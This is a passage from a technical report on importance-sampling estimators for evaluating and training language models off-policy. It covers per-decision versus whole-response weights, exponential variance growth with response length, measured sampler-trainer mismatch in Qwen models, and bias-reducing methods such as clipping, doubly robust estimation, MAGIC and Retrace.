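0.25 × 1.6 × 1.25 − 0.25 × 0.4 × 5 = 0

The result is zero because β, not π, generated the second token. Restoring the suffix ratio gives the correct value of 0.6 but also brings back the ratio's noise. An unbiased gradient therefore needs either the suffix ratio or action values for π's own continuations. The training methods in both papers use neither. They compute one advantage from the final rewards of β's responses and apply it to every token.

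### Lower variance in every term, higher variance in total

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that shortening the weights can reduce the variance of each term without reducing the variance of their sum. The variance of the sum also includes the covariances between terms, which change when the weights are shortened. Rowland and colleagues acknowledge the same limit to their result.

The counterexample has two steps and two actions, 1 and 2. β picks each action half the time, and π picks action 1 with probability 0.6 at both steps. The first reward is always 1. The second is 1 for action 2 and 0 for action 1. π's true score is 1.4, and the four possible episodes are equally likely under β:

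| Actions | Total reward | w | Whole-response estimate | Per-decision estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.92 | 2.16 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.44 |

Both columns of estimates average 1.4. The variance is 0.12 for the whole-response estimator and 0.2448 for the per-decision one, which therefore needs about twice as many episodes for the same precision. Splitting each variance into its parts shows where the difference arises:

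| Part of the variance | Whole-response | Per-decision |
|---|---|---|
| First reward's term | 0.0816 | 0.0400 |
| Second reward's term | 0.1728 | 0.1728 |
| Twice the covariance | −0.1344 | 0.0320 |
| Total | 0.1200 | 0.2448 |

The prefix ratio halves the variance of the first term, as Rowland and colleagues' result requires. But at the second step, π tends to avoid the action that earns a reward, so the whole-response ratio is low when the second reward arrives. This lowers the first term as the second rises, and their errors partly cancel. The prefix ratio removes this cancellation because the first term no longer depends on the second action.

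Liu, Bacon and Brunskill also prove that the per-decision estimator is at least as good if, from every starting state and for every position k, the weight up to k is positively correlated with that same weight multiplied by any reward received by then. Roughly, π must be more likely than β to take the paths that earn more, which is plausible when π is close to the best possible policy. In the counterexample, the correlation between w and the weighted second reward is negative.

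Two more of their examples show that whether the per-decision estimator lowers the variance can depend on π's action probabilities. In both, action 2 earns a reward of 1 at each step, and π chooses action 1 at the first step with probability 0.6. The examples differ only in the probability that π chooses action 2 at the second step. When that probability is 0.6, the per-decision estimator lowers the variance from 0.5424 to 0.4528. When it is 0.4, the estimator raises the variance from 0.2304 to 0.2688.

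For a language model, the question arises when a grader scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Prefix ratios should usually help when the target model does better than the source at the later steps. It is less certain that they help when the target model is weaker. Both estimates use the same log-ratios, so an evaluator can compute both and compare their sample variances, although these become unreliable when a few weights dominate.

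Liu, Bacon and Brunskill find stronger reasons to prefer shorter weights in long problems, but their conditions rarely hold for language models. The variance of the per-decision estimator grows no faster than T² if, for example, the largest possible token ratio multiplied by the discount factor is at most 1. Discounting reduces each successive reward by a fixed fraction, so the early rewards, which have short weights, dominate the sum. Without discounting, the condition holds only if no token ratio exceeds 1, which requires the two policies to be identical.

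### Ratios of state frequencies

In a board game or a navigation task, many histories lead to the same state. The prefix ratio differs between these histories, even though the future depends only on the current state. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the product of ratios by weighting each state by how often π visits it relative to β, and shows how to estimate that ratio from β's data alone. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) distinguishes the two weights as the cumulative and the marginal density ratio.

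The two are closely related. Writing d_t for the probability of a state and action at step t, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that

E_β[ρ_1:t | s_t, y_t] = d_t^π(s_t, y_t) / d_t^β(s_t, y_t)

The state-frequency ratio is the average prefix ratio over all histories that lead to the same state and action. In the first counterexample, both opening actions lead to the same state. A second action of 2 has a prefix ratio of 0.96 or 0.64, depending on the first action. The average is 0.80, which equals π's probability of 0.4 divided by β's 0.5. The resulting estimator has a variance of 0.20, less than the per-decision estimator's 0.2448 but more than the whole-response estimator's 0.12.

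Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that, under mild assumptions, the whole-response estimator's variance grows exponentially with the number of steps, T. With exact state-frequency ratios, the variance grows no faster than T² if both those ratios and the single-step ratios are bounded and the state frequencies settle smoothly over time.

None of this gain carries over to ordinary text generation, where the state is the whole text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the average runs over a single history:

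d_t^π(s_t, y_t) / d_t^β(s_t, y_t) = π(y_1, …, y_t | x) / β(y_1, …, y_t | x) = ρ_1:t

Zhang, Ye and colleagues reach the same result and attribute it to deterministic transitions, since appending a token fully determines the next state. Determinism isn't enough, because the transitions in the counterexample are also deterministic and the two ratios differ there. The result holds because two different texts never lead to the same state.

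Another example from Liu, Bacon and Brunskill shows how variance can stay high when the state preserves early choices. The first action leads into one of two separate chains of states, and later actions have no effect. Each step gives a reward of 1 in one chain and 0 in the other. π always enters the rewarding chain, while β enters each chain half the time. Even with exact state-frequency ratios, the estimate from one episode is either 0 or about 2T, with a variance of about T². The first action can still be identified from every later state, so the ratios can't average over different first actions.

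Jiang and Li study the general case in which the state is the entire history and the reward comes only at the end. They prove that no unbiased estimator can have a variance below

Σ_t E_β[ρ_1:t−1² × Var(V^π(s_t) | s_t−1, y_t−1)]

where V^π(s_t) is the expected reward if π continues from s_t. The sum runs from the initial state to the final reward. Squared prefix ratios multiply every source of randomness outside the policy. The bound assumes no other knowledge of the problem, and Jiang and Li note that the problem becomes easier if different histories can count as the same state.

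This bound is less severe for plain text generation than it looks. Once the model has chosen a token, the next state is certain, so most of the variances in the sum are zero. The remaining variance comes from differences between prompts, random output from tools, and noise in the grader. If a grader scores the same response differently on different occasions, the squared whole-response ratio multiplies that noise. With a deterministic checker and no tools, only the variation between prompts remains, so the bound does not rule out an estimator with much lower variance than importance sampling.

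Histories can also be merged by hand. Rowland and colleagues show that w can be replaced by its average over responses that share a summary, provided the summary determines the reward. The estimate stays unbiased and its variance cannot rise. The best summary is the reward itself. In the two-token example, the rewarded responses aa and ba have weights 2.56 and 0.16, which average 1.36. Multiplying each reward by 1.36 gives the correct score of 0.68 and lowers the variance from 1.18 to 0.46.

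The average weight of 1.36 is hard to find because it equals π's probability of earning the reward divided by β's, or 0.68 / 0.5, and 0.68 is the quantity being estimated. Estimating the average weight from the same data brings no improvement. In the batch aa, aa, ba, bb, the three rewarded responses have an average weight of 1.76, which gives 3 × 1.76 / 4 = 1.32, the same as the ordinary estimate. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove a corresponding equivalence for fixed datasets when linear regression supplies the average weight.

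## How the weights spread out as responses get longer

In the running example, two-token responses have weights between 0.16 and 2.56, and 100 responses from β have an effective sample size of about 54. As responses get longer, the average weight stays at 1, but the variance grows exponentially, even when the two policies differ very little at each token.

### The variance as a product

The chi-squared divergence measures the mismatch at one token. In state s_t it is

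χ²(s_t) = Σ_v β(v | s_t) × [π(v | s_t) / β(v | s_t) − 1]²

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. The token ratio averages 1 under β, so this is simply the ratio's variance. A variance is the mean square minus the squared mean, which gives E_β[ρ_t² | s_t] = 1 + χ²(s_t).

Zhang, Ye and colleagues assume that the ratios at different positions are independent. The expected value of a product is then the product of the expected values:

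E_β[w²] = E_β[ρ_1²] × … × E_β[ρ_T²] = (1 + χ²_1) × … × (1 + χ²_T)

Here χ²_t is the average of χ²(s_t) over the texts that β generates. The variance of w is E_β[w²] − 1. For a large sample, 1 / E_β[w²] is the effective sample size as a share of n, which this report calls the effective share.

In a language model the mismatch depends on the text so far, so the product formula can be too high or too low. Suppose the first ratio is 1.6 or 0.4 as before, and the second token has χ² = 0.72 after one opening and 0 after the other, an average of 0.36. If the second-token mismatch follows the opening with ratio 1.6, then E_β[w²] = 0.5 × 2.56 × 1.72 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 2.28. If it follows the other opening, the result is 1.42. The product formula gives 1.85 in both cases.

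Exponential growth doesn't require independence, however. If χ² is at least δ in every state, each token multiplies the second moment by at least 1 + δ, whatever came before, so E_β[w²] is at least (1 + δ)^T.

### The running example at 100 tokens

Suppose π keeps its initial behavior and repeats the previous token with probability 0.8 at every position. The token ratio is then always 1.6 for the token that is more likely under π and 0.4 for the other, and β samples each half the time. In this case the ratios are independent, with χ² = 0.36 at every position, so E_β[w²] = 1.36^T.

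| Tokens | E_β[w²] | Effective share | Median weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.85 | 54% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 4.6% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 4.8 × 10⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The median falls because a ratio of 1.6 and a ratio of 0.4 multiply to 0.64, which is less than 1. The logarithms of the two ratios are +0.470 and −0.916, which average −0.223, so the log-weight falls by 0.223 per token on average. This rate is the KL divergence from β to π.

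A 100-token response has a weight above 1 only if at least 67 of its tokens are ones that π prefers. β generates such a response about once in 2,300 attempts. Nearly all weights are close to zero, but their mean is exactly 1, so a few must be enormous.

The importance-weighting identity implies that, for any group of responses, the average weight under β equals the group's probability under π when responses outside the group count as zero. About 99% of π's 100-token responses contain at least 70 preferred tokens, so this group accounts for about 99% of the expected weight, but only about 1 in 25,000 of β's responses belongs to it. A batch of 1,000 responses from β has a 96% chance of containing none from this group, and the average weight in such batches is about 0.006.

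The self-normalised estimate would not show how severe the problem is, because it stays within the range of observed rewards. The effective sample size would also understate the problem. Its minimum is 1, which for 1,000 responses is a share of 0.1%, billions of times the true value.

### A small mismatch on a long response

This example is extreme, since π and β disagree strongly at every token. A milder case is χ² = 0.001 per token. If β gives each of two tokens probability 0.5, π then gives them probabilities of about 0.516 and 0.484.

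At χ² = 0.001 per token, the effective share is 90% for a 100-token response. It falls below 10% after about 2,300 tokens. At 1,000 tokens it is 1 / 1.001^1000, or about 37%, and at 10,000 tokens it is about 1 in 22,000. For small χ², the share is roughly e^(−Tχ²), where T is the number of tokens, so it depends only on the product of length and mismatch. Halving the mismatch therefore allows responses twice as long at the same share.

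### How much the prefix ratio helps

If every position has the same χ² = δ, Zhang, Ye and colleagues' formula compares the whole-response ratio with the prefix ratio as follows:

Var(w) / Var(ρ_1:t) = [(1 + δ)^T − 1] / [(1 + δ)^t − 1]

As δ approaches zero, this tends to the ratio T/t given earlier. With a larger mismatch it grows like (1 + δ)^(T−t), exponentially in the number of tokens still to come. For T = 2,000:

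| χ² per token | Variance ratio at token 100 | Variance ratio at token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 22 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 61 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 21,000 |

Consider a 10,000-token response with χ² = 0.001 per token. Weighting the first token by the whole-response ratio gives an effective share of 1 in 22,000, while weighting it by its own prefix ratio gives 99.9%.

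Prefix ratios help little with late tokens, because the variance of the ratio at token t, (1 + δ)^t − 1, also grows exponentially. In this example, about the first 2,300 tokens keep an effective share above 10%, however long the response is, and the remaining 7,700 fall below it.

### Why the log-ratio spreads like a square root

The logarithm of the prefix ratio is a sum of t log-ratios. If these are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², their sum has variance tσ² and standard deviation σ√t. The standard deviation grows more slowly than t because positive and negative deviations partly cancel. In the running example, each log-ratio is −0.223 plus or minus 0.693, so after 100 tokens log w has a mean of −22.3 and a standard deviation of 6.9.

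For a small mismatch, σ² is close to χ² and the mean log-ratio is close to −σ²/2. At χ² = 0.001, if log w is roughly normal, the weights spread as follows:

| Tokens | Mean of log w | Standard deviation | Weights within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.05 | 0.32 | 0.69 to 1.3 |
| 1,000 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.22 to 1.6 |
| 10,000 | −5 | 3.2 | 0.0003 to 0.16 |

The downward drift grows in proportion to length, while the spread grows with the square root of length, so the drift eventually exceeds the spread. A typical 10,000-token response from π would have a log-weight of about +5, or a weight near 150. About 1 in 1,300 of β's responses has a weight at least that high, and these responses account for half of the expected weight.

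Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested the square-root rule while training Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to solve mathematics problems using Python. They measured the standard deviation of the log prefix ratio at each position after 50, 100 and 150 training steps. All three curves closely followed σ√t, with σ fitted to the data. Some training methods therefore widen their clipping limits with √t.

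In the same experiment, a fixed limit that allowed prefix ratios between 0.5 and 5 clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones. If the log-ratios were normally distributed and the ratios averaged 1, clipping 20% would imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 in the log-ratios and an effective share of about 70%. Weights with this spread are still usable, but the responses had at most 8,000 tokens and came from a recent version of the model.

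The square-root rule describes errors that vary in sign. Consistent errors grow in proportion to t instead.

### Exponential lower bounds

Choosing a different importance-sampling estimator does not always avoid the problem. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) constructs a task on which both the per-decision and the self-normalised estimator need exponentially many episodes.

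The task has T steps with two actions each. The states form an upper and a lower chain, and the episode starts on the upper chain. Action 1 moves one step along the upper chain, while action 2 drops to the lower chain, where no reward is reachable. The only reward is 1, for choosing action 1 at the last upper state. β picks each action half the time, and π always picks action 1, so π's true score is 1.

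Under β, an episode earns the reward with probability 2^−T and then has weight 2^T. Every other episode contributes zero. The variance from n episodes is therefore

(2^T − 1) / n

for both the whole-response and the per-decision estimator, which coincide because the only reward comes at the end. The token ratio is 2 or 0 at each step on the upper chain, so χ² = 1 there, and the growth rate of 2 per step matches 1 + χ².

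For the self-normalised estimator, an unsuccessful batch gives zero divided by zero. Guo and colleagues set the estimate to 0 in that case, which is its value when π picks action 1 with probability just below 1. As soon as one successful episode appears, the estimate is exactly 1. It is too low on average by

(1 − 2^−T)^n

With T = 20 and 1,000 episodes, this shortfall is 0.999. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2.4 million episodes. Self-normalisation limits the size of the error but doesn't change the number of episodes needed to find the reward. The ordinary estimator also returns 0 in 99.9% of batches of 1,000 episodes, but it returns 1,049 when exactly one episode succeeds.

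The exponent depends on the number of decisions at which the policies differ. Guo and colleagues study policies that choose among fixed blocks of actions, called options. If π and β share blocks that are each at least J steps long, and differ only in how often they choose them, the worst-case growth falls from 2^T to 2^(T/J). In a simulated taxi task with noisy observations, blocks of two or three steps reduced the mean squared error by about an order of magnitude. Likewise, in text, a token to which both policies give the same probability has a ratio of 1, so if the policies differ at 30 positions in a 2,000-token response, only those 30 ratios affect the product.

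A constructed example proves that exponential growth is possible, but not that it is common. The exponential growth that Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove for the whole-response ratio holds much more generally. Let c be the average KL divergence from β to π per step, over the states that β visits in the long run. If the policies differ, then with probability 1

w^(1/T) → e^(−c)

as T grows. A single weight therefore shrinks roughly like e^(−cT), and so does the weighted return, although its expected value remains π's true score. In the running example, c is 0.223 and e^(−c) is 0.8, the factor by which the median weight fell with each token.

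The variance bound follows from this shrinkage. The chance that a weighted return exceeds half the true score falls exponentially with T. Outcomes below that level contribute at most half of the mean, so the rare outcomes above it must be exponentially large to contribute the rest. The variance depends on the squares of these outcomes, so it also grows exponentially with T. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill also show that the per-decision estimator has exponential variance if discounting is weak and π keeps earning rewards at a steady rate.

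These theorems assume that the process keeps returning to the same regions of its state space. Text generation violates this when the state is the whole text so far, because the text keeps growing and no state recurs within a response. A model that conditions on only a fixed number of recent tokens could satisfy the assumption, but real responses also end. The results are therefore more useful as evidence about the general mechanism than as precise forecasts for a particular language model. However, the proof supports the square-root rule without requiring the ratios to be independent. Subtracting the drift and a bounded correction from log w leaves a martingale, whose steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add.

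### Measurements on language models

How quickly the weights fail depends on the mismatch per token. Li and colleagues measured this mismatch in two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, during training on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. One sampler generated responses with parameters stored in FP8, an 8-bit number format. Another used the usual 16-bit format but kept the model's initial parameters throughout 40 training steps. Responses had at most 377 tokens.

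The FP8 sampler's log-probabilities differed from the trainer's by about 0.02 nats (natural-log units) per token throughout training, or about 2% in probability. For the 16-bit sampler, the numerical difference stayed below 0.001 nats. Over a long response, the FP8 errors added up to 8.9 nats. The average log-ratio under the sampler can't be positive, so this corresponds to a typical whole-response ratio of e^(−8.9), or about 1 in 7,300.

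For normally distributed log-ratios, Li and colleagues give the effective share as e^(2μ), where μ is the mean log-ratio. For whole responses with μ = −8.9, this is about 1 in 54 million. The conversion is only a rough guide. For 100 tokens of the running example, it gives a second moment of 2 × 10¹⁹, but the true value is 2 × 10¹³.

With the stale sampler, the total gap per response kept growing by about 0.7 nats with each training step, enough to halve the typical whole-response ratio each time. Up to step 20, the mean gap per token also grew roughly in proportion to the square of the distance the parameters had moved. As long as this relation holds, doubling that distance reduces the effective share about as much as quadrupling the response length.

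Even single-token ratios became unreliable on Qwen3-1.7B, where their effective share fell below one half at step 11. The mean log-ratio was then −0.15. If the log-ratios were normally distributed with that mean, the share would still be 74%, so a few extreme ratios caused much of the drop. A share of one half means χ² = 1, the same mismatch as in Guo and colleagues' construction. If every token had this mismatch independently, a 20-token response would have an effective share of about one in a million.

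The mismatch also spread across more tokens during training. On Qwen3-0.6B, with a correction that subtracts the sampler's average gradient at each position, the 1% of tokens with the largest gaps accounted for 78% of the total mismatch at step 5 and 11% at step 40. By then, removing a few tokens would no longer have eliminated most of it.

Keeping the sampler's initial parameters for 40 steps is a severe test. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a sampler that received new parameters after every step, so its tokens were on average 2.85 versions old. In one run, they regenerated every response whose token ratios had an effective share below one half, which was only 0.3% of responses. But responses can pass this check and still have very uneven whole-response ratios. Li and colleagues cite *Stable Asynchrony*, in which, at delays of two to twelve steps, the effective sample size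 of whole-response weights collapsed before the KL divergence from the sampler had grown.

### Isolated tokens with very large errors

A response can have a small average mismatch and still contain a few badly mismatched tokens. *LongCat-Next*, a 2026 report by the Meituan LongCat Team on a model for text, images and sound, describes tokens that had a probability above 0.4 under the sampler and as little as 0.01 under the trainer. The other tokens in the same response differed by only about 0.001 on average.

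One such token divides the whole-response ratio by 40, which lowers its logarithm by 3.7. About 1,800 tokens with probability 0.5 would each have to be off by 0.001 in the same direction to have the same effect. But in a 1,000-token response, the same token changes the geometric mean of the per-token ratios by less than 0.4%.

The Meituan team observed these errors during reinforcement learning on image understanding. Mismatch and entropy (the randomness of the model's choices) rose together, and the model began to generate garbled text. The team attributes this to a feedback loop in which unlikely tokens enter the training data and training then makes them more likely. The effect was worst on long responses, where the mismatch accumulates and later text builds on the faulty tokens.

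Outliers also occur without such a breakdown. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares the two engines on one sentence that Qwen3-8B generated for a competition problem. They agreed almost exactly at most positions, but at one the sampler's top choice was "that", while the trainer gave a probability of 0.56 to a colon and a line break. In the same paper's training of Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap per batch was small, but the largest gap reached about 1.0. The paper describes this figure both as a difference in probability and as a difference in log-probability. A difference in log-probability fits the plotted quantity and means that the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7. A difference in probability would mean that one engine gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

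VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, was built to test whether these errors matter. The study compared it with an ordinary sampler by training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, without importance weights and with a single update per batch. With the ordinary sampler, the reward on test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while with VeXact it reached 0.534. Leaving the mismatch uncorrected can therefore harm training too, even when the average error is small.

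### How accurate the probabilities need to be

The effective fraction of the sample is approximately e^(−Tχ²), so keeping half of the sample effective requires Tχ² to be no more than ln 2, or about 0.69. The square root of χ² is the typical relative error in a token's probability.

| Tokens | Largest χ² per token | Typical error in a token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0069 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.00069 | 2.6% |
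| 10,000 | 0.000069 | 0.8% |

For small, roughly normal errors, χ² is about twice the mean log-ratio. If Li and colleagues' per-token gaps are read as mean log-ratios, the effective share would fall to one half after about 17 tokens with the FP8 sampler, and after at least 350 with the 16-bit sampler, whose gap is below 0.001 nats. Solutions to hard mathematics problems often run to several thousand tokens, and any staleness adds to the mismatch. At those lengths, exact whole-response weights need a sampler and trainer that agree much more closely than these did.

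## Estimators that accept some bias or use a model to reduce variance

Exact whole-response weights are rarely practical for long responses, so most practical estimators modify the calculation. Some alter or omit ratios, which lowers the variance but biases the estimate. Others use a model to predict part of the reward, which leaves less for the weights to correct.

### Capping, dropping and clipping weights

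The simplest changes need only the recorded rewards and weights. Han and Hu describe them as a function f applied to the ratio, with f(1) = 1 so that nothing changes where the policies agree. Truncation replaces w with min(w, C), where C is a cap. Masking keeps the weights inside a chosen range and sets the others to zero, which discards those responses. Clipping moves each weight outside the range to the nearest limit. In the running example:

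| Rule | Weights of aa, ab, ba, bb | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.56, 0.64, 0.16, 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| Cap at 2 | 2, 0.64, 0.16, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Drop weights above 2 | 0, 0.64, 0.16, 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Clip to between 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The cap of 2 changes only the weight of aa. The average estimate becomes (2 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.54, a bias of −0.14. The variance falls by 40%, to (2² + 0.16²) / 4 − 0.54² = 0.71. More responses reduce the variance but not the bias, so the capped estimator has the lower mean squared error for up to 23 responses, and the ordinary estimator has the lower error from 24 onwards. The cap should therefore be higher when there is more data.

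Truncation and masking can only lower a weight, so the estimate is too low when rewards are positive and too high when they are negative. Masking loses more than truncation because it removes a response's entire contribution. In this example, masking discards aa, which π generates 64% of the time. Clipping also raises small weights, so its bias can be positive or negative. As the clipping range narrows towards 1, the estimate approaches β's score.

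Capping the weights helps little when the policies are far apart. In the 100-token version of the example, a cap of 2 lowers the average weight from 1 to about 0.0016, so the estimate would be close to zero even if every response earned the full reward.

### Leaving out decisions that do not matter

Bossens and Thomas propose a more selective change in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022). Their estimator sets the ratio to 1 in states where the choice of action hardly affects the reward. Let A be the product of the omitted ratios and B the product of the others, so that w = AB. Then

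E_β[wR] = E_β[A] × E_β[BR] + Cov(A, BR)

Since A averages 1, using B alone gives a bias of −Cov(A, BR). The estimate is too low if the omitted ratios tend to be high when the weighted reward is high.

Suppose the running example has a third token that does not affect the reward, and π again matches the previous token with probability 0.8. The third token's ratio is independent of everything before it, so the covariance is zero. Omitting this ratio reduces the variance from 1.77 to 1.18 and introduces no bias. The second token's ratio has to stay because that token determines the reward.

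Bossens and Thomas offer two ways to choose which states to omit. One searches over sets of states and estimates the squared bias and variance of each choice from the data. The other fits a model, uses it to compute the action values under π, and omits a state if all its actions have nearly equal values at every time step.

The main comparisons used the second method. In one task, an agent walks along a line where nearly every move is forced. With 1,000 episodes on the largest line, omitting the forced moves cut the mean squared error of whole-episode weighting from 0.30 to 0.003. The gain was much smaller in a taxi task with 2,000 states. At an effective horizon of 250 steps, the self-normalised estimator's error rose from 441 to 473.

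The search is harder in text because a prefix seldom recurs, so a rule has to generalise from one text to another. For example, a model might predict that the choice between two synonyms does not matter. Bossens and Thomas's bound on the bias also depends on the number of omitted ratios, so small errors could add up over thousands of tokens.

### Combining recent ratios with state frequencies

Yuan, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *SOPE*, keep the n most recent ratios before a reward and replace the earlier ones with a state-frequency ratio. The weight on reward r_t is

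[d^π(s_t−n, y_t−n) / d^β(s_t−n, y_t−n)] × ρ_t−n+1:t

where d is how often a policy reaches a state and action. With n = 0, this is the state-frequency estimator. With n equal to the full length, it is the per-decision estimator. Exact frequency ratios would introduce no bias, but in practice a model has to estimate them, and its errors can push the result in either direction. A larger n relies less on that model and more on a long product.

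In two small control tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that mean squared error was lower at some intermediate n than at either extreme. They left open how to choose n without knowing the true score.

In ordinary text, the state is the full prefix, and the exact frequency ratio of a prefix equals its prefix ratio, so every n gives the same weight, ρ_1:t. The method could help only if a summary of the text replaced the full prefix, and a summary that omitted something relevant would add bias.

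### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimator takes in exact ratios and a value model Q̂(s_t, y_t), which predicts the expected reward if π continues after token y_t. Jiang and Li start from the per-decision recursion, V_t = ρ_t × (r_t + V_t+1). At each token, they weight only the difference between the outcome and the prediction, then add the average prediction back:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × (r_t + D_t+1 − Q̂(s_t, y_t)), with D_T+1 = 0

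Here V̂(s_t) = Σ_v π(v | s_t) Q̂(s_t, v), the model's average prediction over π's choices. The estimate from one response is D_1.

A wrong value model causes no bias, because the token ratio turns an average over β's choices into one over π's:

E_β[ρ_t Q̂(s_t, y_t) | s_t] = V̂(s_t)

The model's terms in the formula cancel on average, leaving ρ_t × (r_t + D_t+1), which is the per-decision recursion. By induction backwards from the last token, each D_t therefore averages to the true value of its state under π. The proof requires that Q̂ not depend on the responses being scored. Jiang and Li meet this condition by fitting the model on one part of the data, scoring the other part, and then swapping the two.

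The running example shows how much the quality of the model matters:

| Value model | D_1 for aa, ab, ba, bb | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 2.56, 0, 0.16, 0 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 1.78, 0.18, 0.58, 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| β's true action values | 0.98, 0.98, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| π's true action values | 0.68, 0.68, 0.68, 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Values for the opposite reward | 2.88, −0.32, 0.48, −0.32 | 0.68 | 1.72 |

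The last model predicts a reward for ending in b instead of a. The estimate is still right on average, but its variance is higher than with no model.

For a fixed prompt and a deterministic checker, Jiang and Li's variance formula reduces to

Var(D_1) = Σ_t E_β[ρ_1:t−1² × Var(ρ_t Δ_t | s_t)]

where Δ_t is the model's error, Q̂(s_t, y_t) − Q^π(s_t, y_t). An accurate model removes all of this variance, however large the weights are. But squared prefix ratios multiply whatever errors remain. With χ² = 0.001 per token, an error at the end of a 10,000-token response adds about 22,000 times as much variance as the same error at the first token.

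The estimator is called doubly robust because accurate values can also make up for wrong ratios. If Q̂ is exact and each token fully determines the next state and reward, the bracket for the last token is zero, which makes the one before it zero, and so on back to the first. The estimate then equals V̂(s_1), whatever the ratios are.

Jiang and Li tested the method on 100-step episodes of Mountain Car, a control task in which a car must build up enough speed to climb a hill. The doubly robust estimator beat both the ordinary and the self-normalised per-decision estimators for all four target policies. Even a constant guess for each step's value usually helped. On a sailing task with random transitions, the self-normalised estimator did as well as the doubly robust one for two of the four policies.

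### What a value model for text has to predict

For a mathematics problem, Q̂(s_t, v) estimates the probability that π reaches the right answer after the current prefix and the token v. The model has to predict this for text generated by β, including false starts that π would rarely produce. It also has to predict whether π could recover from a mistake that β has already made.

Calculating V̂ requires a Q̂ prediction for every token in the vocabulary. A network can output all these values at once, much as a language model outputs probabilities. Training a separate network for V̂ is risky because the proof requires V̂ to be exactly π's average of Q̂. If the separate network tends to predict values above that average, the estimate will be too high.

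Using V̂(s_t) in place of Q̂(s_t, y_t) in the recursion takes less compute. The estimator remains unbiased because ρ_t averages 1, but it does not account for differences between tokens. With π's exact state values, the variance in the example is 0.18 instead of zero.

Training the model on continuations sampled from π at many prefixes gives it the right targets, but requires the generation that off-policy evaluation is meant to avoid. Training it on the recorded rewards requires no new generation, but the model then learns β's values rather than π's. Those values can still be useful, since in the table they reduce the variance from 1.18 to 0.09 without any bias.

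### Self-normalised and blended versions

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the doubly robust estimator without recursion. For one response and no discounting, it is

D_1 = V̂(s_1) + Σ_t ρ_1:t × δ_t, where δ_t = r_t + V̂(s_t+1) − Q̂(s_t, y_t)

The weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimator self-normalises the prefix ratios at each position, so it is biased in small samples but consistent under certain conditions.

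With a single response, every normalised weight is 1. WDR is then an unbiased estimate of β's score if the value model gives every action in a state the same value. Thomas and Brunskill state this result without the condition, but it does not hold in general. If the value model gives π's true action values, a single response in the running example gives 0.68, which is π's score. The direction of the small-sample bias therefore depends on the value model.

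In Thomas and Brunskill's simulations, WDR always had the lowest error among the importance-sampling estimators. The value model alone sometimes had lower error than WDR, particularly when the model was accurate and the transitions were random. Random transitions make δ_t non-zero even with exact value estimates, and large weights then amplify that noise.

Their second estimator, MAGIC, computes a series of estimates, each using weighted data up to some step j and the value model's predictions after it. The series runs from an estimate that uses only the model to WDR. MAGIC averages these estimates with non-negative coefficients that sum to 1, chosen to minimise an estimate of squared bias plus variance.

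MAGIC estimates variance from the spread of the data. Bias is harder to estimate because the true score is unknown, so MAGIC measures how far each estimate lies outside a confidence interval around WDR. With few episodes, the interval is wide, most estimates appear unbiased, and the blend gives more weight to the low-variance model. As data accumulate, the interval narrows and an inaccurate model gets less weight. Until then, the result is biased towards the model's prediction, whether too high or too low.

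In the simulations, MAGIC usually matched or beat the better of WDR and the model. However, the bias check could fail for long responses. If a dataset contains none of the responses that carry most of the weight, the confidence interval may be narrow and miss the true value.

### Cutting each ratio before multiplying

Capping a finished product still lets one large ratio make up for many small ones. Retrace, which Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, caps each token ratio at 1 before multiplying. It uses these cut ratios, or traces, to update a value model:

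new Q̂(s_k, y_k) = Q̂(s_k, y_k) + δ_k + c_k+1 δ_k+1 + c_k+1 c_k+2 δ_k+2 + …

where c_t = λ × min(1, ρ_t), and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The examples here use λ = 1. No product can exceed 1, so the weights cannot explode.

Suppose Q̂ starts at zero for every token in the running example. After opening a, the second token's ratio of 1.6 becomes 1, so the first update gives the opening an average value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 instead of 0.8. It also gives the second tokens their correct values of 1 and 0. On the next pass, V̂ after a is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the opening gets its correct value of 0.8.

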